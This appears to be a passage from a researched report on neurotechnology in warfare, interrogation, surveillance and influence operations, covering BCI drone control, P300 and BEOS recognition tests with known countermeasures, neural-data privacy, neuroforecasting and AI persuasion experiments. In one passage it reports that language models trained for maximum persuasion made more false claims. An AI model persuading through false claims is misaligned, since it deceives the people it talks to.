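Enemark accepts part of the argument. If a drone's AI mistook a civilian aircraft for an enemy, a pilot with a BCI might cancel the attack sooner, because brain signals precede hand movements. But the time saved may be small. Suppose a pilot needs three seconds to notice the mistake and decide, and 0.3 seconds to press a switch. A BCI that detected the command instantly would cut the total from 3.3 seconds to three, or by 9%. An EEG device that took two seconds to detect the command would raise the total to five seconds.

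A commander could also use the time saved to demand faster decisions instead of more careful ones. Enemark points out that operators under pressure already trust automated systems too much, and blames this for incidents in which Patriot air defence crews failed to override the system when it misidentified friendly aircraft. He fears that a BCI would make this worse. If the drone's AI sent information straight into the pilot's brain, the pilot might come to feel that the two were one, and overriding it would no longer make sense. Mantellassi and Madziwa also worry that operators might be unable to tell a machine's input from their own thoughts, which would complicate legal responsibility.

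That fear depends on a device that can write detailed information to the brain, which N3 aimed for but has not publicly achieved. Enemark's point about excessive trust applies to ordinary screens today and is a stronger reason for caution.

Shared control can obscure what the user chose, even if the interface only reads brain signals. Suppose a pilot is selecting one of two vehicles to attack, and the decoded signal favours the first by 60% to 40%. The AI copilot's camera and mission data favour the second by 80% to 20%. If the software multiplies these probabilities together, as a speech decoder does with its language model, it will select the second vehicle with a probability of 73%, though the pilot may have meant the first. The log would show a brain signal followed by an attack, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the pilot had chosen the target.

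Lee and colleagues acknowledge that copilots may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. In their experiment, a mistake put a block on the wrong cross, and the researchers knew every possible goal in advance. On a battlefield, the software would have to list the possible goals itself. If it left out an option, such as not attacking anyone, the pilot could not easily choose it.

Imagined movement is also a poor trigger for a weapon because people imagine movements they don't intend to make. A decoder that runs continuously will also sometimes detect a command when there is none. If it checks every two seconds and gives a false detection 1% of the time, it will produce 18 false commands an hour. A pilot could switch the decoder on by hand only when needed, but control would then depend on the hand again.

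An aircraft could also use brain signals to take control away from the pilot. Enemark cites a report that sensors in the helmet of Tempest, a fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, would let AI take over if the pilot lost consciousness or was overwhelmed by stress. Taking over from an unconscious pilot makes sense, but doing so because of stress is much riskier, since workload classifiers often raise false alerts.

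### How secure are the devices?

A BCI adds another connected device that an enemy could attack. Mantellassi and Madziwa cite research showing that networked BCIs are vulnerable to intruders, who could steal recordings or insert false signals that cause unwanted movements. Other researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to an EEG recording can make a decoder produce the wrong output while the recording still looks normal. These are mostly laboratory findings and do not establish that anyone could do this remotely to a protected military system.

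Jamming is probably the simpler threat. An enemy can already jam the radio link to a drone, and a BCI doesn't protect that link. A wireless headset would add a second link that could fail. The drone would need a safe default, such as holding its fire and returning, for when commands stop or become inconsistent.

A copilot could make tampering harder to notice. A corrupted brain signal would often make an unassisted cursor or drone wander, but a copilot might turn the same signal into a smooth movement towards a plausible but wrong target. Engineers could guard against this by requiring a separate physical action, such as pressing a switch, before any weapon fires. That would also protect against stray thoughts and decoding errors, but it would give up the speed that was supposed to justify the brain interface.

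## Can states use brain data for surveillance and interrogation?

Chinese companies and schools have put brain sensors on workers and pupils, and police in India and Dubai have used EEG in murder investigations. The police tests can detect that a cooperative person recognises something, but they are much less reliable when the person resists, as suspects often want to, or when innocent people also have reason to recognise it. No one has demonstrated a way to read thoughts covertly from a distance.

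### How the P300 test detects recognition

The concealed-information test uses the P300, the brain's involuntary response to something rare or meaningful. Suppose someone has stolen a ring and only the thief and the police know what is missing. The suspect sees the word "ring" mixed in with "watch", "necklace" and other jewelry. An innocent person's brain should respond similarly to all of them, while the thief's should respond more strongly to "ring". The suspect must also press a different key for one unrelated item, which forces them to pay attention. The test is designed to detect recognition rather than lying, so the suspect does not have to answer any questions about the crime.

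A single P300 is hard to see in the noise, so the software compares averages. Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*. They took 46 responses to the stolen item and 46 to the others, drew random samples from each set, and compared their averages. They repeated this 1,000 times and classified a person as guilty if the stolen item produced the larger average response in at least about 95% of the rounds. This rule should wrongly flag roughly 5% of innocent people even if all the items mean the same to them.

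In early work, Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin identified 90% of guilty volunteers with no false alarms, according to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*. Farwell later marketed the method as "brain fingerprinting" and reported 100% accuracy. *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, which Donchin co-wrote with Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues in 2012, called Farwell's review of the evidence misleading.

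Kim and colleagues made the test harder and more realistic. All the volunteers handled jewellery from five boxes, and half the volunteers secretly stole one piece. The innocent volunteers therefore knew every item, as a shop's employees would. The standard method still cleared 29 of the 30 innocent people, but it identified only 15 of the 30 thieves.

### How suspects can beat it

The test compares a suspect's responses to relevant and irrelevant items, so a suspect can spoil it by making the irrelevant items meaningful. In a 2004 experiment, Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues taught guilty volunteers to do something secretly, such as wiggling a toe, whenever certain irrelevant items appeared. In one version of the test, this cut the detection rate from 82% to 18%.

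Rosenfeld's group then designed the Complex Trial Protocol, which separates the moment of recognition from the decision about which key to press. *Evidence of memory from brain data*, a legal and scientific review, explains that the two tasks otherwise compete for attention, which shrinks the P300. The new version has resisted several countermeasures in the laboratory. In another approach, researchers tell people after each answer whether they seem to have been caught, and measure how their brains react. In *The effect of mental countermeasures*, mental tricks weakened the ordinary recognition signal, but the reaction to feedback still separated guilty from innocent volunteers fairly well. A randomly chosen guilty volunteer would have had a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one 86% of the time.

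Information leaks cause the opposite error, a false positive. An innocent suspect may recognise the murder weapon if a newspaper or a careless detective has named it. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* links false positives to such leaks and missed offenders to countermeasures, problems that better electrodes would not fix.

The best field record for concealed-information tests comes from Japan, where police run about 5,000 a year, measuring skin conductance and other bodily responses without brain sensors. *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures* cites one Japanese field report in which the test incriminated no innocent people. Field figures are less certain than laboratory ones because investigators do not always learn who was guilty. But the P300 test, which uses EEG, has no independent public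 record close to that scale, so police who want to test for recognition have little reason to start with it.

### Has machine learning made the tests better?

Machine learning has improved the P300 test in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues trained EEGNet, a small neural network, on some volunteers and tested it on others. The network identified 23 of the 30 thieves, compared with 15 for the standard method, and wrongly flagged one innocent person. To get more training data, the team mixed each volunteer's recordings with a few from other people. This did not help the network identify more thieves, but it cut the number of innocent people flagged from four to one.

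A second neural network did worse, catching 24 thieves but flagging six innocent people, and the best of the simpler machine-learning methods caught 22 and flagged seven. Thirty innocent volunteers are also too few to measure a low error rate, since one mistake in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. The volunteers were healthy people in their twenties who risked losing about $30, and none had been trained to beat the test. South Korea's Supreme Prosecutors' Office paid for the work, so at least one justice system is interested in using the method.

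Higher reported accuracies need more scrutiny. *Bi-GRU Based Deception Detection using EEG Signals* (Avola, Bilal and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% accuracy at telling lies from truth in a public dataset of casual deception. That result would be useful to police only if the network was tested on people who were not in its training data, because EEG differs so much from person to person that a network can learn to recognise individuals. Kim and colleagues found that training and test subjects overlapped in one of the only two earlier studies that had applied deep learning to the EEG-based concealed-information test.

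### Lie detection in a scanner

*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes two ways to use fMRI in an interrogation. One is to show the suspect a picture of the crime scene and look for signs of familiarity. The other is to look for signs of extra mental effort, on the assumption that a liar has to work to suppress the truth. But anxiety or a difficult question can also increase mental effort, and a well-rehearsed lie may take very little.

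Laboratory studies have often reported accuracy of around 90% or more, but with cooperative volunteers. In a 2011 study by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues, a scanner test identified every volunteer who was concealing knowledge of a date, but only 33% when the volunteers made tiny finger and toe movements at chosen moments. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* adds that doing mental arithmetic during the control questions can hide the difference between truth and lies. A suspect can also spoil the scan by moving their head, and the method, like fMRI language decoding, fails without cooperation.

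American courts have not accepted fMRI lie detection. Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, describes the case of Lorne Semrau, a Tennessee man accused of defrauding public health insurers, who tried to use fMRI scans in his defence. He passed one test and failed another, then passed the second when he retook it. The expert who ran the tests conceded that they could not show whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully. A judge excluded the evidence in 2010, partly because nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012.

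### India's police and courts

India has used brain tests in criminal cases more than any other country with a public record. Its main method is Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), which the Bengaluru company Axxonet developed. The suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to phrases such as "I pulled a knife". The software then looks for signs of what its inventor called "experiential knowledge", which comes from taking part in an event rather than just hearing about it. Police have used BEOS in at least 700 investigations since the early 2000s, according to *Police used brain forensics in 700 cases*, ThePrint's reprint of a 2025 investigation by Jonathan Moens for *Science*.

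The evidence for BEOS is poor. In the study that Axxonet cites most often, about half of the 110 participants stole from a piggy bank and the rest only learned the facts of the theft. BEOS reportedly identified about 90% of the thieves and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. But no peer-reviewed journal has published the study, and Axxonet keeps its methods secret. A committee of neuroscientists appointed by the Indian government found in 2008 that irrelevant phrases were as likely as relevant ones to produce the signal BEOS looks for. If so, BEOS cannot do what its makers claim. The forensic authorities disbanded the committee.

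That same year a court sentenced Aditi Sharma and her partner to life in prison for poisoning her former fiancé, after a trial that relied heavily on BEOS. The Bombay High Court later released both on bail. Stanford Law School's *Update on Indian BEOS case* (2009) reports that the court found no real evidence tying the partner to the crime.

The Supreme Court of India held in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010) that forcing anyone to take a brain test, a polygraph or a "truth serum" violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Prosecutors cannot use the results of even a voluntary test as evidence, but they can use anything the police find with its help. For example, if a suspect's brain responds to the word "well" in a voluntary test and the police then find a knife in a well, the knife is admissible.

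This gives police a reason to keep testing, and BEOS still influences judges. ThePrint reports that judges have relied on it in bail rulings because the rules of evidence are looser at that stage. In one case, a man accused of rape and murder took the test seven years after the crime. The result pointed to guilt, and the court refused bail. In another, a judge released a headmaster accused of raping a seven-year-old pupil, writing that only BEOS and two other tests had enabled him to reach a conclusion. The Supreme Court later overturned that decision on procedural grounds.

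Consent also offers suspects limited protection. Carnegie Council suggests that some agree to brain scans to avoid harsh police interrogation. Abdul Wahid Shaikh, acquitted nine years after his arrest over the 2006 Mumbai train bombings, says police forced him to take some of his tests.

Courts were still dealing with such requests in 2026. In August, three men accused of leaking a medical entrance exam asked to take a polygraph and a brain-mapping test to show their good faith (The Pioneer, *Delhi court seeks CBI response on accused's plea for lie detector test*, 2026). Investigators objected that suspects could not dictate how to run the case, and the court dismissed the request (Hindustan Times, *NEET paper leak*, 2026). In September, the Delhi High Court ruled that a complainant cannot make an unwilling suspect take a truth-serum test (Thapliyal, *Complainant Can't Force Unwilling Accused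 To Undergo Narco Test*, 2026).

The technology has also spread to security organisations abroad. A Singapore security company bought BEOS-related equipment in 2018. A forensic scientist from India's National Forensic Sciences University trained a Bangladeshi company that says it advises the country's military and intelligence agencies. Farwell says he sold his own system to Pakistan's government. In the US, however, a 2001 review by the government's audit office found that the CIA and FBI did not expect to use brain fingerprinting.

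### Dubai's murder cases

In January 2021, Dubai Police announced their first use of brain fingerprinting, in a warehouse murder case. According to Gulf Today (2021), officers showed crime-scene pictures to people who had been there, and one man's brain produced strong waves when he saw a tool used in the killing. But people who work in a warehouse are likely to know its tools. A fair test needed a detail that an innocent worker could not have known, and the article does not mention one.

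The police say they use the system carefully. Al Amir reports in *Brain fingerprinting* that they tried it in nearly 40 mock crimes before using it in two murder investigations. They need permission from prosecutors and the suspect's consent, and an officer stressed that a memory of a crime does not prove guilt because a witness would have one too. But the article also repeats claims that the test is more than 99% accurate and almost impossible to fool. Rosenfeld's experiments with the standard P300 test give good reason to doubt those claims. The National reported that it was unclear whether a Dubai court would admit a confession obtained with the test's help.

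Dubai was still interested in August 2026, when Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, covered a police podcast about a doctoral thesis on "memory prints" in murder cases. The newspaper described the method as one that would help future investigations, although the police had said five years earlier that it had already helped solve a case.

### From one suspect to a crowd

A test that is useful on a few suspects can be almost useless for screening. Suppose a security agency screens 10,000 people, 10 of whom are hiding relevant knowledge, using a test that catches 90% of those who are hiding something and clears 95% of the rest. The test would flag 9 of the 10, but also about 500 of the 9,990 innocent people. Fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would be hiding anything.

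The table applies the same sum to error rates from mock crimes.

| Test | Source | Guilty caught | Innocent flagged | Expected result among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, standard method | Kim and colleagues | 50% | 3% | 5 of 10 found, 333 innocent people flagged |
| P300, EEGNet | Kim and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 8 found, 333 flagged |
| P300, second neural network | Kim and colleagues | 80% | 20% | 8 found, about 2,000 flagged |
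| BEOS, unpublished study | ThePrint | About 90% | About 5% | 9 found, about 500 flagged |

Retesting everyone who was flagged would help if the errors were random. About 25 innocent people and 8 guilty ones would still be flagged. But an innocent person who failed because the item meant something to them would probably fail again.

A failed test is much more reliable evidence of guilt when police have already narrowed the field. If one of ten suspects is guilty, the same 90% and 95% figures mean that a suspect who fails has a 67% chance of being guilty. That could help detectives decide where to look next, but it would be a very poor basis for a conviction.

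Screening also requires investigators to know which details to ask about. Police know what a thief took, but an agency looking for a future attacker may not know the target. John Meixner and Rosenfeld tested a method for such cases in 2011. Twelve volunteers planned a mock terrorist attack, and the researchers looked for the city, date or method that produced the largest P300. They identified 10 of the 12 without knowing the plans in advance. This is the most relevant result for intelligence services, but the volunteers had just studied their plans, and the list of options included the right answers.

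### Caps and headbands in China

In April 2018, Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese companies were using EEG caps to track workers' moods and fatigue. Production-line staff at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric wore sensors in their caps, and managers reportedly used the readings to adjust the pace of work. The report is reasonable evidence that some companies tried the devices, but it offers little evidence of whether the devices worked.

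The most striking figures came from people promoting the technology. An official at the state power company's Zhejiang branch said profits had risen by about 2 billion yuan since it introduced brain monitoring in 2014. The official did not compare the branch with similar ones that did not use the caps, so the rise could have had other causes. Deayea, a Shanghai company, said that drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed railway regularly wore its caps and that the caps detected fatigue with over 90% accuracy. No independent test has publicly confirmed either claim. EEG sensors worn by drivers and pilots elsewhere gave weak results, which is a good reason to doubt that a cap could read a factory worker's emotions.

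The classroom case is better documented. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* filmed pupils at a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, wearing headbands made by BrainCo. A light on each headband showed red if the software classified the child as concentrating and blue if distracted, and the scores went to teachers and parents. One boy said his parents punished him for low scores. The footage caused an outcry on Chinese social media, and at the end of October the local education authority told the school to stop using the headbands.

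Neither the school nor BrainCo showed that the lights tracked learning. A child thinking hard about football may look as focused as one working on fractions. But children were punished whether or not their scores were accurate, and a government could likewise use an unreliable headband to intimidate people. The suspension shows that public anger can stop such a scheme in China, at least in one school.

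### Who can obtain data from consumer devices?

A state might not need to issue headsets if enough people buy their own. Mantellassi and Madziwa cite the Muse and Emotiv EEG headbands as examples of consumer neurotechnology. Meta's muscle-sensing wristband can reveal finger movements and handwriting but not unspoken thoughts. The companies that sell these devices can also hold a user's name, payment details and times of use, which may be more useful to an investigator than the brain signal.

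In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that all but one of the companies had access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. Almost two-thirds could share data with third parties in some circumstances, and only 14 let users delete their data.

Removing names from brain recordings would not fully protect users. In 2016 Sarah Laszlo's team at Binghamton University identified all 50 participants in an experiment from their EEG responses to a series of images. The experiment used laboratory equipment and carefully chosen pictures, and identification usually gets harder when the recordings come from different days or cheaper headsets. An agency would also need an earlier recording labeled with the person's name to find a match. For now, it could identify a headband's owner much more easily from an email address or a phone's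 location.

Agencies could buy brain data or legally demand it. In a 2022 report, which the government released in 2023, an advisory panel told the US Director of National Intelligence that American intelligence agencies were buying large amounts of commercial data, some of it sensitive. American investigators can also demand data through warrants and other court orders, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Some places now have privacy laws for neural data. There is no public evidence that any agency has bought or demanded such data in bulk.

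It is also unclear what an agency would do with the data. A meditation headband with a few electrodes mostly reveals crude patterns related to sleep, alertness and movement. It does not record what the wearer was looking at, and without that a P300 means very little. An app that controls the screen could supply that information. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of banks, numbers and faces while they wore a cheap Emotiv headset. The P300 responses reduced uncertainty about private facts, such as a person's bank or the first digit of a PIN, by roughly 15 to 40% compared with guessing. This is a plausible way to spy on one person, but it requires a malicious app and a target willing to watch flashing images.

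### Why sensors have to be close to the head

Physics also protects people who do not wear a device. EEG, fNIRS and fMRI all need equipment on, around or very close to the head. MEG does not need contact, but the brain's magnetic field is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. The field from a small patch of active brain weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so moving a sensor from 3 centimetres to 3 metres away would make the signal about 10,000 times weaker, far below the noise of today's best sensors even in a shielded room.

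A hidden sensor in a headrest or a pair of earphones is more plausible, though movement and weak signals would still be problems.

### What AI can learn without a brain sensor

Cameras, microphones and phones work at a distance, and billions of people already carry or walk past them. Face recognition can identify people in a crowd without their cooperation. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of people in the phone records of 1.5 million users. Messages reveal even more, because people write down what they think and whom they trust. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that a language model could guess traits such as a writer's location, income and sex from Reddit posts with about 85% accuracy, and models have improved a lot since then.

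AI is much less reliable at detecting emotions or lies. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that facial movements are a poor guide to emotion, partly because people often scowl when they are not angry and often do not scowl when they are. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, in which a virtual border guard questioned travellers while software checked their faces for signs of lying. In an early test with 32 people, the system was about 76% accurate. At a 24% error rate, it would falsely accuse 2,400 out of 10,000 honest travellers.

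Brain sensors may therefore give an agency evidence that a person recognises something they have never mentioned, which phones and cameras usually cannot do. Eye tracking can sometimes provide this evidence too. The agency would need the person in the room, some cooperation from them and a well-chosen secret detail to test, whereas it can search a phone without the owner's involvement.

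## Can neurotechnology make influence operations stronger?

Influence operations try to change what people believe or do, using propaganda, false accounts and targeted messages. Neurotechnology might help by recording brain activity to show which messages work, or by stimulating the brain to alter a person's mood or judgement directly. Recordings would probably add little to what language models can already do. Stimulation has small or unreliable effects on healthy people's thinking and needs a device at the head. No public evidence shows that any weapon can control thoughts from a distance, though some officials and analysts believe that weapons can affect the brain remotely.

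### What Chinese and NATO writers expect

In 2017 Major General He Fuchu, a genomics researcher who helped run the PLA's Academy of Military Science, predicted that the brain would become "a new combat space". *Minds at War* (Kania, 2020), a survey of PLA writing, reports that he also expected weapons that would interfere with people's consciousness. Other PLA authors argue that the outcome of future wars will depend on "mental dominance", or disrupting an enemy's thinking while protecting one's own. Their proposed methods include deepfakes on social media and magnetic stimulation that would improve the thinking of Chinese troops.

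These ideas have become more respectable in China. Landoni writes in *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* that some people in the PLA once dismissed them as the work of a few enthusiasts, but that military universities and state-supported laboratories now work on them. One strand is "cognitive modelling", the attempt to simulate how a particular target will respond to a message before anyone sends it. Landoni cites a RAND study that found China's abilities in this area uncertain and perhaps limited.

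NATO puts more emphasis on information. *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from NATO's chief scientist, describes efforts to exploit human thinking to disrupt or change decisions. The report describes neuroscience as one of seven necessary fields, but its examples are mostly propaganda, disinformation and social media. *The Three Swords* (2025), the magazine of a NATO training centre, similarly describes cognitive attacks as hostile information activities.

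PLA authors and NATO differ in emphasis, since both follow social media and neurobiology. Both would be interested in a false video that misleads a commander, but PLA authors are more likely to also treat the commander's brain as a physical target to monitor, enhance or impair.

NATO's intentions are not entirely clear either. In the foreword, the chief scientist calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare, but the main text describes the alliance's research as purely defensive. NATO has started 20 research activities on the subject, 14 of which are not open to the public.

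Giordano (2026), who has worked on NATO's studies of cognitive warfare since 2018, argues in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* that it is more than psychological operations "with better tools". But NATO's definition covers "any means" of altering behaviour, so evidence that propaganda works does not show whether neuroscience would make it more effective.

### Can a few brains predict a crowd?

Neuroforecasting uses brain responses from a small group to predict what a much larger public will do. Researchers record the brain activity of a few dozen people while showing them songs, advertisements or appeals for money. They average the participants' responses to each item, often measured in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in anticipating rewards. They then check whether the items with the strongest responses did best among people outside the study.

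In an early test of whether brain activity can predict persuasion, Emily Falk and colleagues in 2012 scanned 31 smokers watching advertisements from three anti-smoking campaigns. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex put the campaigns in the same order as the increase in calls to a helpline, while the smokers' own opinions did not. However, a random ranking of three campaigns would be right one time in six.

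Later fMRI studies forecast the popularity of songs and videos, the success of small loans and the effectiveness of advertisements, according to *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*. *Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes* (Veillette, Heald and colleagues, 2023) reports that EEG, which is much cheaper than fMRI, can also carry predictive information. But the relationships between brain activity and market outcomes are often modest. In a 2012 study of teenagers listening to unfamiliar songs, Gregory Berns and Sara Moore found a correlation of about 0.3 between activity in the ventral striatum and later sales, so brain activity accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in sales.

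The most useful finding for an intelligence service may be that the volunteers need not closely resemble the public. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) reports two experiments on internet markets. Forecasts based on people's choices varied in accuracy with how representative the sample was, while forecasts based on brain activity were better than chance whether or not the sample was representative. One explanation is that people share an early emotional response to an item, but their final choices differ more because of their circumstances and habits.

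An agency that cannot run polls in a hostile country might therefore test its messages on emigrants. But Genevsky and colleagues did not test decisions such as whether to trust a government or surrender to an enemy, which are very different from choosing a product online.

A weak forecast can still be useful if an operator has many messages to choose from. Suppose there are 100 messages whose persuasiveness follows a bell curve. The most persuasive will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the operator picks the message with the highest brain response, using a measure that has a correlation of 0.3 with persuasiveness, the expected persuasiveness of that message is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above average.

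However, the operator could also test the messages on ordinary people online. If that test had a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain would be 1.25 standard deviations. Adding the brain measure would raise the correlation to √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58 and the gain to about 1.46, assuming the two measures did not overlap. The operator would have to scan a group of people to get this improvement of about 17%, and any overlap would make the improvement smaller. Scanning would make more sense where online testing was impossible or would expose the operation.

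### AI models that simulate a brain's response

Meta's TRIBE models could remove the need to scan people for each new message. They do the reverse of a decoder, predicting the fMRI response to a video, sound or text. Separate AI models first turn the pictures, soundtrack and words into numerical features. Another network then combines these and predicts activity once a second at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface.

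d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe the first version, which won a competition to predict brain responses to films. Its average correlation with the real recordings was about 0.21 for films unlike those it had trained on. That sounds very low, but brain scans contain a lot of noise, so even a perfect model would score well below 1.

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin" of human neural activity, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), the technical paper, reports that TRIBE v2 predicted brain activity better than chance across most of the cortex when people watched videos with sound. Its predictions were best in the regions that process sound and language for podcasts, and in the visual regions for silent clips. *RABBiT* (2026), which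 introduces a rival model, uses TRIBE v2 as a baseline on spoken stories outside the rival's training data. Predicting the brain's response to a story is a different task from predicting whether the listener will believe it.

One test came closer to what an advertiser or propagandist would want. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps* (2026) compared the model's output with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay. The researchers reduced each second of predicted brain activity to a single number:

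e(t) = √[(1/V) Σ P(t,v)²]

P(t,v) is the predicted response at second t and point v on the cortex, and V is the number of points. The score is high when the model predicts strong responses across the cortex, whether activity is rising or falling. The score failed to predict the replays. This counts against using overall brain response as a measure of engagement, but a score based on particular regions might do better. People may also replay a moment without being persuaded by it.

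A more basic limit on TRIBE's value to a propagandist is that its only information about a new video comes from the video itself. It may have learned from brain scans which features people respond to, but it cannot detect how a particular audience feels this week. A model trained on records of which messages changed people's minds would be a more direct tool.

### What language models can do without brain data

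The largest experiment on AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, used no neural data. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use, such as giving more facts, raised it by up to 27%. A version designed to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

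Giving the models personal information about each participant added less than one point on average. This weakens the case for brain data, whose main appeal to propagandists is that it would let them tailor messages to individuals. Other evidence is more favourable to tailoring. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 debated more persuasively than human opponents when it knew basic facts such as a person's age and politics, but had no clear advantage without them. An operator could get these facts from a social media profile.

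Real elections are harder to influence than abstract opinions. Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot before the 2024 US presidential election, and a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were closer to ten points in Canada and Poland. All these volunteers had agreed to talk to an AI, whereas the target of an influence operation can ignore the message. However, today's models are much more capable than those in the experiments.

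A conversation also gives the model much of what an operator might hope to learn from a brain sensor. If someone replies that they distrust a politician's tax policy, the model can address that objection. An EEG headband might show that the person is tired or paying attention, but it would not identify the objection. No one has publicly shown that a headband can detect when its wearer is easiest to persuade.

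To test whether brain data makes messages more persuasive, researchers could choose some messages with it and others without it, send each set to a randomly selected group, and compare how much opinions change. Until someone does this with political messages, there is little reason to think that a good language model would be much more persuasive with brain data.

### What stimulation does to mood, attention and judgement

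If brain stimulation could change people's judgement directly, an influence operation would not need a persuasive message. The two most common methods are transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, and transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses a coil to induce brief currents in the brain. Researchers compare them with sham stimulation, which feels similar but delivers little or no effective stimulation.

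The evidence on mood comes mainly from people with depression. TMS is an established treatment, but patients normally need many sessions. Results for tDCS conflict. In a 2023 trial by Gerrit Burkhardt and colleagues of 160 patients already taking antidepressants, those given real tDCS did no better than those given a sham. A year later Rachel Woodham and colleagues tested ten weeks of treatment at home on 174 people. Scores on a depression scale fell by 9.4 points with real stimulation and 7.1 with the sham. The difference of about two points may matter to patients, but producing it took ten weeks of cooperation. In healthy people, single sessions have shown no reliable effect on mood.

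A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found that one session of tDCS did not reliably improve attention or other mental skills in healthy people. A 2016 review found slightly faster reactions, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A US Air Force laboratory found that tDCS kept up attention for longer than caffeine did in people who had been awake all night. But that experiment had only about ten people in each group, and it concerned helping one's own troops rather than influencing an opponent.

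A few experiments have changed judgements that matter in politics. In 2016 Colin Holbrook and colleagues used TMS to reduce activity in a region near the front of the brain that helps detect conflict and threats. They reminded 38 volunteers of death and showed them essays by immigrants, including one that criticised the United States. Compared with volunteers who received sham stimulation, those who received TMS expressed about a third less belief in God, angels and heaven, and rated the critical immigrant about 28% more favourably.

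Holbrook's team repeated the experiment in 2020 with a better control, in which they stimulated a different part of the brain instead of using sham stimulation. TMS again reduced religious belief after a reminder of death, but not after a neutral topic. The effect on group bias did not reappear, possibly because the researchers used a university instead of a country as the group. So stimulation can shift some answers on a questionnaire shortly afterwards, but only in certain circumstances, and it did not let the researchers implant a belief of their choice.

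All of this requires equipment at the head. Electrodes have to touch the skin for current to flow, and ultrasound needs gel or water because air reflects almost all of it. A magnetic coil does not need to touch the skin, but its field weakens very quickly. For a simple circular coil of radius a, the field at a distance z along its axis, relative to the field at its centre, is

B(z)/B(0) = [a² / (a² + z²)]^(3/2)

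If a coil has a radius of 4 centimetres, its magnetic field 2 centimetres away, roughly where the outer brain would be, is 72% of the maximum. A metre away, it is about 0.006% of the maximum. A covert operator could not use such a coil to stimulate a passer-by, let alone a crowd.

### Where the claims about Chinese brain weapons come from

Radio waves and microwaves travel long distances, so claims about remote weapons usually involve them. In the early 1960s Allan Frey reported that people hear clicks or buzzing when pulses of microwaves reach their heads. The pulses heat tissue slightly, and its sudden expansion sends a pressure wave to the inner ear. This shows that a device can produce a sensation from a distance, but not that it can insert a thought or change an opinion.

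The best-known official accusation against China came in December 2021, when the US Commerce Department imposed sanctions on the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 related institutes. The department referred to "purported brain-control weaponry" but did not describe a weapon, a test or a victim. It may have had classified evidence. In public, the expression goes back at least to the forecast by He Fuchu, a former president of the academy. Kania had translated that forecast in similar words almost two years before the sanctions.

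The English expression "brain control" is also ambiguous. Kania explains that PLA researchers mostly use it to mean controlling a machine with a BCI, and that they have a separate expression for controlling someone else's brain. He Fuchu clearly meant the hostile sense, but the Commerce Department's wording could describe either a drone that a soldier steers by thought or a device that attacks the mind.

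The Washington Times (2025) quotes the Pentagon's December 2024 report on China as saying that the PLA was exploring "neurocognitive warfare" capabilities, with no further detail.

Robert McCreight, an American security specialist, coined the term "NeuroStrike". In December 2023, he and three co-authors applied it to China in a report for the CCP Biothreats Initiative, a research group. The Washington Times (2023) summarised their claims, which covered radio waves that cause drowsiness, agents that disturb sleep and drugs that alter people's genetic make-up. The claims also covered some items that are not weapons, such as glasses that keep the wearer awake.

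The group based its conclusions on Chinese military publications, including two recent studies and a 2022 paper on psychological warfare. Such publications are good evidence of what interests some PLA researchers, but not of a working weapon, because military authors everywhere write about technologies that nobody has built. Neither newspaper article cites a captured device, a field test or a purchase. The 2025 article adds sound weapons to the list, but that claim comes from the same group's reading of another Chinese paper, so it does not independently confirm the group's earlier claims.

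### Havana syndrome

In late 2016 American officials in Cuba began to report sudden head pain, dizziness and ringing in their ears, often after a strange sound or feeling of pressure. More than 1,500 US officials around the world have since reported similar experiences, which the government calls anomalous health incidents. The suffering is real, but its cause is still unknown and may differ from case to case.

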